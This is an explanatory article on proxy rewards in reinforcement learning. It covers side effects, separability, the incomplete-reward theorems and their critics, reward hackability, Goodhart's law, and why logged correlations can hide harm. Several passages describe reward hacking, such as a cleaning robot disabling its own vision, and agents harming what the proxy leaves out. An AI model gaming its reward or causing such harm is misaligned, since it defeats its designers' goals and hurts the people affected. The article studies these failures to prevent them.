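# Reward functions that penalise downstream harm, and whether correlations can reveal the harm a proxy leaves out

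## What does it mean to separate a proxy reward from the wider system?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model, to make sequences of decisions. The program receives a number, the reward, as it acts, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward covers only part of what people care about, so a program that gets better at raising it may damage the rest. Researchers have tried to detect such damage in advance and to write rewards that account for it. Both efforts depend on knowing when someone can safely pursue a measured goal without considering the wider system.

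### Reward as the designer's instruction

The field calls the decision-making program an *agent* and everything it acts on the *environment*. The word "agent" is a term of art and implies no wishes or plans. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the objective as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

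$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0,\pi\right]$$

Here R is the reward function, s₀ is the starting state, and the sum inside the brackets is the *return*. Tasks with no natural end need a discount factor γ, a number below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ and so keeps the sum finite. Discounting also gives later rewards and losses less weight. With γ at 0.99, a loss 500 steps ahead counts for less than one per cent of the same loss now.

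A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits given less weight according to the discount. The expected return is the sum, over all pairs, of occupancy times reward. Training changes how often the agent visits each pair, while the reward for each pair stays fixed.

In this scheme, the designer specifies what they want only through the reward function R. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the designer defines a reward function that should achieve the goal when maximised, rather than writing the goal into the agent. For example, an agent in a maze might receive −1 for every time step, which favours the shortest path, whether or not that path crosses somebody's flowerbed.

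Many researchers accept some version of the "reward hypothesis", which says that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected cumulative reward. Murphy says that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, and adds that a single state is often not enough to tell whether the agent has met a goal. For instance, it may take several frames of video to judge whether a Minecraft player has sheared a sheep for wool. Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists, there is no guarantee that anyone can write it down.

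### The box and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption beforehand. The paper describes this as a general problem. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

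The *true reward* covers everything the designer cares about. In the example, this includes delivering the box, keeping the vase whole and the sockets dry, and much else that no one would think to mention. The *proxy reward*, or proxy, is the measurable stand-in the agent trains on, here the delivery of the box. The *wider system* is everything the agent can affect that the proxy does not measure.

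A *side effect* is a change to the wider system that the task did not require. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave a similar definition on the podcast AXRP, using the example of a robot that breaks a vase it could have gone around. *Downstream harm* is a loss of true reward that the agent's actions cause, often later, outside what the proxy measures.

A broken vase is both a side effect and a harm, but not every side effect is harmful. Krakovna recalled an example from Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on the problem, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it is a loss if the water is special in some way. She concluded that a useful measure of impact probably cannot be neutral about human values. Amodei and colleagues likewise say that a side effect everyone likes does not need to be prevented,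 though they expect side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of things may already reflect what people prefer. Harm can also occur without a side effect in the strict sense. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that should not run over cats but, outdoors, may be unable to avoid running over ants.

A proxy can give an accurate reading and still leave out harm. In the vase case, the box really does arrive. In *reward hacking*, as Amodei and colleagues use the term, the agent finds an easy solution that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an absence of visible mess disables its own vision. Writers disagree about where reward hacking ends and side effects begin. Murphy classes the imagined agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory as reward hacking, while Krakovna counts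 it as a side effect. The vase is the more instructive case here because making the proxy more accurate would not help. Current systems still have this gap, and *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looks for it in the automated checks that grade software agents.

### Value separability

Decision theory already has an exact notion of what it is to evaluate one part of an outcome and ignore the remainder. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, calls a set of variables separable from the others if the ranking of its values agrees with the ranking of whole outcomes, for every way of fixing the other variables. Write m for the measured quantities, u for the unmeasured ones and U for true utility. Then *value separability* requires that, for any m, m′, u and u′,

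$$U(m,u)\ge U(m',u)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad U(m',u')\le U(m,u').$$

In Weirich's example, a diner prefers a sandwich with cheese to one without, whether the meat is ham or beef, so cheese is separable from meat. But nobody can rank a first glove without knowing the second, because a right-hand glove is the better choice if the second is a left and the worse choice if the second is a right. Wealth and security are an example closer to reward design. More wealth makes a person better off if their security is good, but if it is poor, a conspicuous gain in wealth can make the same person worse off by inviting kidnappers. A reward based only on wealth would then reward the agent for making some people worse off, even if nothing the agent did affected security.

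Weirich also requires a constant ranking to match the ranking of the items by themselves. A diner may prefer less pepper to more when tasting it alone, but prefer two dashes to one on either of two salads. The ranking is then the same for both salads but contradicts the ranking of pepper by itself. Similarly, a proxy has its own ranking, which has to agree with the true one.

The condition is also weaker because it concerns only how options are ranked. If an extra apple adds less to a basket that already holds many bananas, the condition still holds as long as more apples are better than fewer. Theorems by Gérard Debreu and William Gorman show that when separability holds for enough groups of the variables, a sum of separate scores can represent the whole ranking. Additive utility is therefore the most favourable case for a designer who wants to measure one thing and leave out the others.

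### Causal separability

A proxy can be unsafe even in the most favourable case, where values separate perfectly. Suppose a garden has a lawn and some vegetable beds, with health scores x and y, and the owner's true utility is x + y. These values separate perfectly because more x is better at any fixed y. But the lawn and the beds share one water tank, which holds 12 units in an ordinary week. A point of lawn health takes 2 units of water and a point of vegetable health takes 1. The owner has always sent a third of the water to the lawn, but a controller rewarded only for x sends all of it there.

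| Share of water to the lawn | Lawn, x | Vegetables, y | True utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (the old rule) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| One half | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| All of it | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The proxy triples, the vegetables die, and true utility falls by four points, even though the owner's values have not changed. The problem lies in the phrase "for every way of fixing the other variables". A decision theorist can hold y fixed while comparing values of x, but a controller that opens a valve cannot, because the water that raises x no longer goes to y. Theorems on incomplete rewards make this pattern precise for a broad class of problems.

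A second condition is needed, then, and it has to concern what actions do. The term *causal separability* has no established definition. The one that follows is this reference's own, made by joining decision theory's idea of separability with the study of side effects, with causal inference, and with medicine's long experience of judging drugs by stand-in measurements. Let π₀ be the *reference policy*, the behaviour that produced the data on which the designer judged the proxy. Let Π be the set of policies that training could reach, P(π) the expected proxy return of a policy, and W(π) the expected value of the wider system under it. Causal separability holds on Π if, for every π in Π,

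$$P(\pi)>P(\pi_0)\quad\text{implies}\quad W(\pi)\ge W(\pi_0).$$

In words, policy changes that raise the proxy do not worsen the wider system. From here on, "separability" without an adjective means this condition. When true return is P + W, separability guarantees that any gain in the proxy raises true return by at least as much.

The converse does not hold. If a point of lawn health in the garden instead requires 1 unit and a point of vegetable health requires 2, the old rule yields x = 4 and y = 4, and the greedy controller yields x = 12 and y = 0. True utility rises from 8 to 12, even though the vegetables still die. A failure of separability therefore shows that there is a loss, but we cannot tell from the proxy whether the loss outweighs the gain.

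The definition also depends on value separability more than it may appear to. We can only call the wider system "worse off" if we can rank its states without first knowing the measured quantities. In the glove example there is no such ranking, so W has no clear meaning.

The condition also depends on Π, so the same proxy can be separable for a weaker learner but not for a stronger one. A clumsy learner may never discover the short path past the vase, so every improvement it can reach leaves the vase standing. A more capable learner with the same reward finds the path and breaks the vase.

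### Three ways for separability to fail

The garden is an everyday case of a *shared resource*. The controller does nothing to the vegetables directly, and watering a lawn is harmless in itself. The loss occurs because water is scarce, and in a wet enough month there would be none. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) describes the same problem in a crop-spraying drone that returns to fields it has already treated, wasting energy. The paper notes that capping the reward does not remove the problem, since an agent may still take more than its task needs.

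An action can lead to harm through a *direct causal path* even when nothing is scarce. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. If the proxy is floor area covered, each further metre both raised the proxy and dirtied the floor. The paper notes that such effects can arise even when the objective matches what the user wants, because the machine's knowledge is incomplete. Software agents can also cause harm directly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools that developers have built for such agents, attributes harmful incidents to tools that permit irreversible actions, such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases.

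The hardest failures to see are those where an agent causes harm after a delay, by changing how other people or agents behave. Imagine that an office robot earns reward for each dirty cup it clears. It does this so well that the staff stop carrying their own cups to the sink, and after some months nobody washes up at all. The robot has not broken or used up anything, and its reward even improves because there are more cups to clear. The loss appears only when the robot breaks down, which is so far in the future that the discount factor gives it almost no weight in training. There is little evidence so far of such failures at scale. *How are AI agents used?* raises the possibility that agents which edit encyclopedias and web pages in bulk could make what people read less diverse, but describes structural risks of this kind as mostly theoretical.

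### Two kinds of test

Before training an agent hard on the proxy, a designer could use two kinds of test to check whether separability fails. A *correlational test* looks for statistical association in data gathered without changing the agent's behaviour. An *interventional test* changes the agent's behaviour, or the system around it, and measures what follows.

The garden shows how much their results can differ. Suppose the owner's records cover dry, ordinary and wet weeks, in which the tank held 6, 12 and 18 units of water, with a third always going to the lawn. The lawn scored 1, 2 and 3 in those weeks, and the vegetables scored 4, 8 and 12. The two scores are perfectly positively correlated, so a correlational test would suggest that whatever is good for the lawn is good for the vegetables. But if the owner intervenes in an ordinary week and sends half the water to the lawn, the lawn's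 score rises from 2 to 3 and the vegetables' score falls from 8 to 6. In the records, both scores rose and fell with the rain because the split never changed. The intervention changes the split while the amount of water stays the same, and the split is what a trained controller would change.

SafeLife, a suite of test environments for reinforcement learning, uses an interventional comparison to score side effects. Its worlds are grids of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. In the task that Burden and colleagues study, the agent earns reward for building patterns in marked places, but receives no reward or penalty for what happens to the green patterns already on the board. To score side effects, the software runs the world for 1,000 further steps after the agent has finished, runs it again from the start over the same period without the agent, and compares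 where green cells tend to be. The extra steps matter because damage can be delayed. In one illustration, the agent places a single cell beside a stable green structure, which collapses only some steps later.

Researchers can rerun a simulated grid to test an intervention, but they can't rerun a town or an office, and intervening there may cause the very harm they want to detect. Correlational tests are attractive because they use logged data, which are easy to obtain and often already exist when someone proposes a proxy. It is therefore important to establish exactly what conclusions these tests can support.

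Besides not establishing causation, correlations found in a log may not hold for a newly trained agent. The log samples the occupancy measure of the reference policy, but training moves the agent towards state-action pairs that the old policy seldom or never visited. The garden's records, for example, contain no week in which the lawn got all the water. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) discusses a related problem, distributional shift, in which a cleaning strategy learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. In that example somebody moves the robot, whereas with a proxy reward, optimisation itself takes the agent away from the data that made the proxy look safe, and stronger optimisation takes it further.

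## When does optimising an incomplete reward cause harm?

The garden controller let the vegetables die because its reward left them out and their water could go to the lawn. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the same thing happens in a broad class of problems.

### A budget shared by everything that matters

The model describes the world by n numerical features. True utility U rises with each one. The proxy depends on only k of them, where k < n, and rises with each of those. The other features are *unmentioned*.

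Resources are limited. A cost function C, continuous and increasing in every feature, determines which states are affordable. Each feature i also has a lower bound bᵢ, the worst value it can take. The feasible states are

$$S=\{s: C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } s_i\ge b_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

An optimiser moves the world through S until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. The model assumes nothing else about the route.

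If the optimisation process settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound there. If one of them were still above its bound, the optimiser could lower it without changing the proxy, which would free resources to improve a feature that the proxy does include. The proxy would then rise, so it had not reached its maximum and the process would not have settled there.

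The proof assumes that all features compete for one budget, so letting any feature decline frees resources that an optimiser can use to increase the proxy. A robot would free no resources by breaking a vase in another room, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that damage. The result covers harm through shared resources, but not harm through a direct causal path or through changes in other people's behaviour.

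In the model, separability fails whenever an unmentioned feature starts above its bound and the optimiser reaches the proxy's maximum. That alone does not determine whether true utility falls, as the second version of the garden showed.

### The compactness theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition under which neglecting features guarantees a loss. For every utility level u, the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, must be *compact* (closed and bounded). Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to states that either violate the resource constraint or have utility below u.

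Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds for every u if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any chosen level or below, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough. The proof extends the earlier one. Among feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value, by compactness. The optimiser can still raise the proxy from that state by lowering an unmentioned feature and using the freed resources. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie among states with utility below u.

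Diminishing returns are enough for compactness under some technical conditions. Each further unit of resources put into a feature must add less utility than the last, with the gain tending to zero. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. True utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens when any other pair of features is the proxy.

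### Neth's objections and the balance conditions

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about lower bounds but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. His example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and a state is affordable if

$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

The best feasible state has x and y at about 3.32 each and a utility of about 6.64. An optimiser that uses x as its proxy ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is about 4.25. It can't raise x further because x already uses about 19 units of the available resources (2^4.25), and y uses the remaining unit even at zero.

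The table shows one possible route from (3, 3). The optimiser first uses the spare budget to raise x, then lowers y to raise x further.

| Stage | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget spent on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y reduced to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y reduced to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y reduced to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True utility falls from 6 to 4.25. But if the world starts at (2, 2), true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation causes harm. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the lower bound is low enough, and in the second case the bound at zero stops the decline before it outweighs the gain.

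Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If u is that limit, every feasible state has a utility of at least u, and the feasible states extend downwards without end once we ignore the lower bounds. He demonstrates this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states and the harm from optimising x unchanged, but compactness no longer holds.

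He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy cannot produce the best feasible state. Under Actual Balance, a stronger condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). The first garden satisfies both conditions and the second satisfies neither.

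Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since someone has to know that the present is better than any world in which the feature is at its worst. But people can often judge this. In Neth's example of a university department that maximises its number of publications, plausibly no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing all significance. The condition also requires only a ranking of states. Its weak point is the assumption that the present is already fairly well balanced. At (2, 2), more than half the budget is unused, so even a crude proxy can improve things.

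### Why almost no proxy is safe for every policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, drops the assumption of a shared budget and examines when improving a proxy could never reduce true return. It defines a proxy and a true reward as *hackable* on a set of policies if one policy in the set scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and as *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

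In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. When the robot gains a point on this proxy, the owner can lose at most the kitchen, which is also worth one point.

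This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, while another cleans only the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the attic policy a return of 0.5 and the kitchen policy 0, but their true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy favours the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a sum of occupancy times reward, so it is linear in occupancy. We can picture each policy as a point in space and each reward as an arrow showing the direction in which return increases. If the arrows differ even slightly in direction, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. That step is always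 available from a policy that takes every action with some probability, because such a policy has other policies on all sides of it. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these sets also leave room for small steps in every direction.

The same reasoning applies to separability, though Skalse and colleagues do not use the term. Suppose the reference policy gives every action a nonzero probability, training can reach all nearby policies, and the value of the wider system is also a sum of rewards over states and actions. Separability then holds only if that value is the same for every policy or rises in exact proportion to the proxy. Exact separability is therefore rare in this setting. The more useful questions are how large the loss is and whether training is likely to reach it.

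Skalse and colleagues call their definition of a hackable proxy "arguably too strict", because it counts policies with low proxy return and high true return, which training is unlikely to find. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is not going to solve climate change on the way. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist if the set of policies is finite. Even when a proxy is hackable, training may never produce a policy that hacks it.

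### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* failure occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random error, because selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates may be good, but probably not as good as their height suggests.

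*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up. The garden's records also cover only a limited range.

*Adversarial* failure involves another party with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

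In *causal* failure, the action itself changes the relationship. This failure matters most for tests on logged data, because it can occur without noise and even when people understand the original relationship correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills slow the wind and make the model wrong.

They distinguish three versions. In one, a person changes something that affects both the measure and the goal. For example, scores on two school tests may be correlated because general test-taking skill affects both. If a teacher trains every student in that skill, the skill explains less of the difference between students, and the correlation probably weakens. The students may still be better off, but further training of the same kind can achieve less.

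In another version, the goal affects the measure through an intermediate step, and the person intervenes on that step. For instance, understanding a subject leads to correct answers, which lead to high marks. Handing out the answers raises the marks without improving anyone's understanding. In the remaining version, the person manipulates the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the marks.

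Language models can fail in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a case where informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and training on it produces longer answers that are no better. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, treat hidden common causes, such as informativeness here, as one of three causal structures in which a learner that ignores causation can end up with a misaligned proxy.

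In all these examples, the measure stops tracking the goal, but this need not cause harm. A student who forges a mark learns nothing by it, but keeps what they already knew. Harm occurs only when the action that raises the measure also lowers something valuable, as sending more of the garden's water to the lawn did.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. Harm is more likely if that distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare.

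### Why true return can rise and then fall

A proxy can work well for some time before it causes harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the same picture of policies as points and rewards as arrows. The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and usually many dimensions. Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy increases fastest.

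Inside the solid, this direction is the proxy's own arrow. If the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees away, true return rises as well. Eventually the path reaches a face and turns to run along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, true return falls while the proxy keeps rising. The path turns again at each new face, and true return may start to fall at any of these turns. In Neth's example, true utility likewise rises while there is budget to spare, then falls once x can grow only if y shrinks.

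To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small grid mazes, randomly generated environments and branching trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two to produce ten proxies at increasing distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. True return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which shows that the pattern can occur without a specially constructed case. But the figure counts drops of any size in artificial environments, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

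They also derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose we know that the true reward's arrow is within an angle θ of the proxy's arrow, and that training is currently moving at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow. In the worst case, the true reward's arrow is at an angle of φ + θ to the direction of travel. True return is certain to rise only while φ + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently while cos φ is greater than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when

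$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R\rVert.$$

Here J is the proxy return, η is the occupancy measure, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's arrow, counting only directions in which policies can vary. The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance travelled. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy return rises less than half as fast as it would inside the solid.

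The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It also needs a reliable value for θ. If the designer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgement. The estimate is hardest to make for harms that nobody has thought of, since a designer who does not know that the vegetables matter has no reason to choose a large angle. A strong correlation in the logs does not by itself justify a small angle, because it reflects only what the reference policy did.

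### The long run and the short run

The results about lower bounds and balance concern where optimisation ends, not how soon true utility begins to fall. Neth points out that this timing depends on the route optimisation takes.

Optimising an incomplete proxy can increase true utility in the short run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an *efficient* optimiser, which lowers features the proxy omits only when this helps the proxy. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true utility it adds per unit of cost. If the proxy consists of the k features with the highest sensitivity at the start, then close enough to the start, true utility rises whenever the proxy does.

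In Neth's example, suppose the world starts at (2, 4), where the whole budget is in use and true utility is 6. Exchanging y for x raises true utility to its maximum of 6.64, when x and y are equal, and then lowers it to 4.25. Separability fails from the first step because y falls immediately, but the early changes still increase true utility.

Both assumptions matter. A wasteful optimiser might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the safest response to the worst such optimiser is to switch it off at once. Choosing the most sensitive features requires knowing how much each contributes to true utility. Neth objects that people use proxies precisely because this is hard to measure.

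Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw a similar contrast between strong and limited optimisation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences a fixed reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The agent needs to know of many safe outcomes, because any given one may turn out to be unattainable. As illustrative guesses, they suggest that for a software agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which makes the task harder than it would be in practice. They also prove a version in which the agent can generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the amount of information needed would still be prohibitive.

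Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a small amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on the starting point if it is optimised weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It does not show how to find that proxy, or how strongly to optimise it, without knowing the true reward.

Neth considers the more modest strategy of optimising a proxy until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This does not require an exact measure of true utility, but somebody has to notice when it is falling. He warns that the effects may be delayed, and that unrelated events may hide them or cause a separate decline. A designer who cannot observe true utility directly would need another sign of trouble, and often has only logs of what the system has already done.

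## Does the absence of a correlation show that harm is absent?

The absence of a correlation between an agent's activity and records of harm does not show that the activity is harmless. A designer who finds no correlation may be tempted to infer separability, concluding that the agent can do much more of the same without making anything worse. The inference fails if the activity does cause harm and something in the system or the records hides it.

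### Causal graphs and faithfulness

A *causal graph* shows variables as points, with an arrow from one to another if the first directly causes the second. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, explain that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Striking a match directly causes it to light if the graph contains only those two events, but not if it also contains the heating of the sulphur on the tip.

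A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which can make them correlated even if neither affects the other. In a mixed pile of lead and copper pennies, density and electrical conductivity are correlated because both depend on the metal. The correlation disappears among the copper pennies alone, so anyone who has recorded the metal can remove its effect by comparing pennies of the same metal. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) points out that in practice some confounders always go unrecorded, because nobody can observe every variable.

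Two assumptions connect a causal graph with data. Under the *causal Markov condition*, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it, so two variables are uncorrelated if neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Under *faithfulness*, the data contain no independence except what the Markov condition implies for the graph. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) summarises the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

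A designer who takes a missing correlation as proof of safety is assuming faithfulness. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) notes that this assumption is untestable without any knowledge of the graph. The usual defence is that a violation would require a coincidence. In the standard linear and discrete models, if the strengths of the effects are drawn at random, the probability that they cancel exactly is zero.

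### When two effects cancel

Suppose robots and people share a warehouse. Let A be the robots' activity, M the care people take to keep out of their way, and H the number of collisions. Busier robots cause more collisions directly, but they also make people more careful, which prevents collisions. Measuring each variable from its average, let

$$M=A+\varepsilon_M,\qquad H=A-M+\varepsilon_H,$$

where the two ε terms are independent noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives H = ε_H − ε_M. Activity has dropped out, so A and H are uncorrelated however long the log is. But H rises one for one with A if M stays fixed.

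The table gives four weeks of records in which collisions equal 5 + A − M.

| Robot activity, A | Care, M | Collisions, H |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |

Collisions average 5 a week at both levels of activity. But of the two weeks when care was 3, the one with two more units of activity had two more collisions.

The zero correlation is right in one sense, because more activity brings no more collisions as long as people respond as they did before. But training can change that response. If the robots learn to save energy by running quietly, people may not notice when the robots are busier. People then take no more care than before, and each extra unit of activity adds a collision. People who spend the day stepping aside also get less work done, and a log of collisions does not include that loss.

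The problem can stay hidden even when all three variables are recorded. In these data, activity (A) and collisions (H) are each correlated with care (M) but not with each other. The same pattern would appear if activity and collisions were independent causes of care, and a program that assumes faithfulness would choose that false graph. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, show that researchers can test part of the faithfulness assumption, but only if no effects cancel within a triangle of directly linked variables, and the three warehouse variables form such a triangle.

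Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, point out that if researchers already know the order of the variables, they can test each arrow separately and the problem of faithfulness does not arise. In the warehouse, people take care before any collision, so the designer can reject the false graph and estimate the effect of A with M held fixed, provided that the log includes M and no unrecorded cause affects both M and H.

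Holding the wrong variable fixed can hide an effect that was visible before. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) gives an example from Uhler and colleagues that can be applied to an agent. Suppose each unit of activity causes 0.25 units of harm, and each unit of activity or harm causes 0.5 units of complaints, with equal noise in all three. Activity and harm are then correlated overall, but not among weeks with the same number of complaints. Among those weeks, when activity accounts for more of the complaints, harm tends to be lower, and this exactly cancels the real effect because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Designers should adjust for the common causes of activity and harm, but not for their common effects.

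### Thermostats and clean-up crews

The two effects in the warehouse happened to be equally strong, but a thermostat produces the same result by design. It turns the heating up or down until the room is back at its set temperature, so the weather outside seems to have no effect on the temperature inside.

Kennaway simulated simple control systems of this kind. In one, the outcome is the sum of an outside disturbance and the controller's output. The controller keeps adjusting its output until the outcome returns to target. The table gives the correlations over 1,000 simulated seconds.

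| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output and outcome | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and outcome | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and controller's output | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 here as indistinguishable from zero. Directly linked variables therefore show no detectable correlation, while variables without a direct link are almost perfectly correlated. Longer records and small changes to the settings do not alter this pattern. The argument that cancellation needs a coincidence does not apply, because the controller is designed to cancel disturbances.

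A clean-up crew can hide an agent's effects in the same way but, like any controller, it hides only what it can keep up with. Suppose a delivery agent leaves between 60 and 90 bags of packaging in a courtyard each day, and a crew clears up to 100 bags every evening. The courtyard is clean every morning, so litter has no correlation with deliveries. If the agent then learns to deliver more and leaves 130 bags a day, 30 bags remain after the first evening and 300 after the tenth.

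The crew's timesheets would have given an earlier warning. In Kennaway's simulation, the disturbance did not show in the outcome but showed clearly in the controller's output. Even when he treated a tenth of the disturbance's variance as unmeasured, the measured part had a correlation of −0.947 with the output. It is therefore worth logging both the outcome and how hard people or machines work to keep it steady, because that work is often a cost that the proxy leaves out.

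Compensation can also move harm elsewhere. Kennaway describes a candle placed next to a room thermostat. The thermostat stays at its set temperature, but the heating runs less and the rest of the room gets colder. If the temperature is recorded only at the thermostat, the candle appears to have no effect.

If a central bank adjusts the money supply well enough to keep economic output steady, money and output will look unrelated, but that doesn't mean the bank could safely print any amount of money. In *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, Friedman showed Taylor charts of money growth and output and said it was as if the Federal Reserve had installed a better thermostat in the 1990s.

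### Other effects that a log can miss

Harm that begins only once a threshold is crossed won't appear in the log if the reference policy never crosses it. Suppose a software agent has always sent a server between 200 and 700 requests a minute, and the server fails at 1,000. The log contains no failures, and another year of the same behaviour would add none. Harm can also depend on a condition that never occurred while the log was recorded. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a battery that lights a bulb only if a switch is on. A log from a period when the switch was off would show no connection between the battery's charge and the light.

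They also observe that almost anything could count as a cause of almost anything else in some physically possible arrangement. For example, a dictator could make the number of births in Chicago depend on the price of tea in China. People avoid this absurdity by judging causes over a limited range of circumstances, which is sensible for most purposes, but an optimiser may bring about circumstances outside that range.

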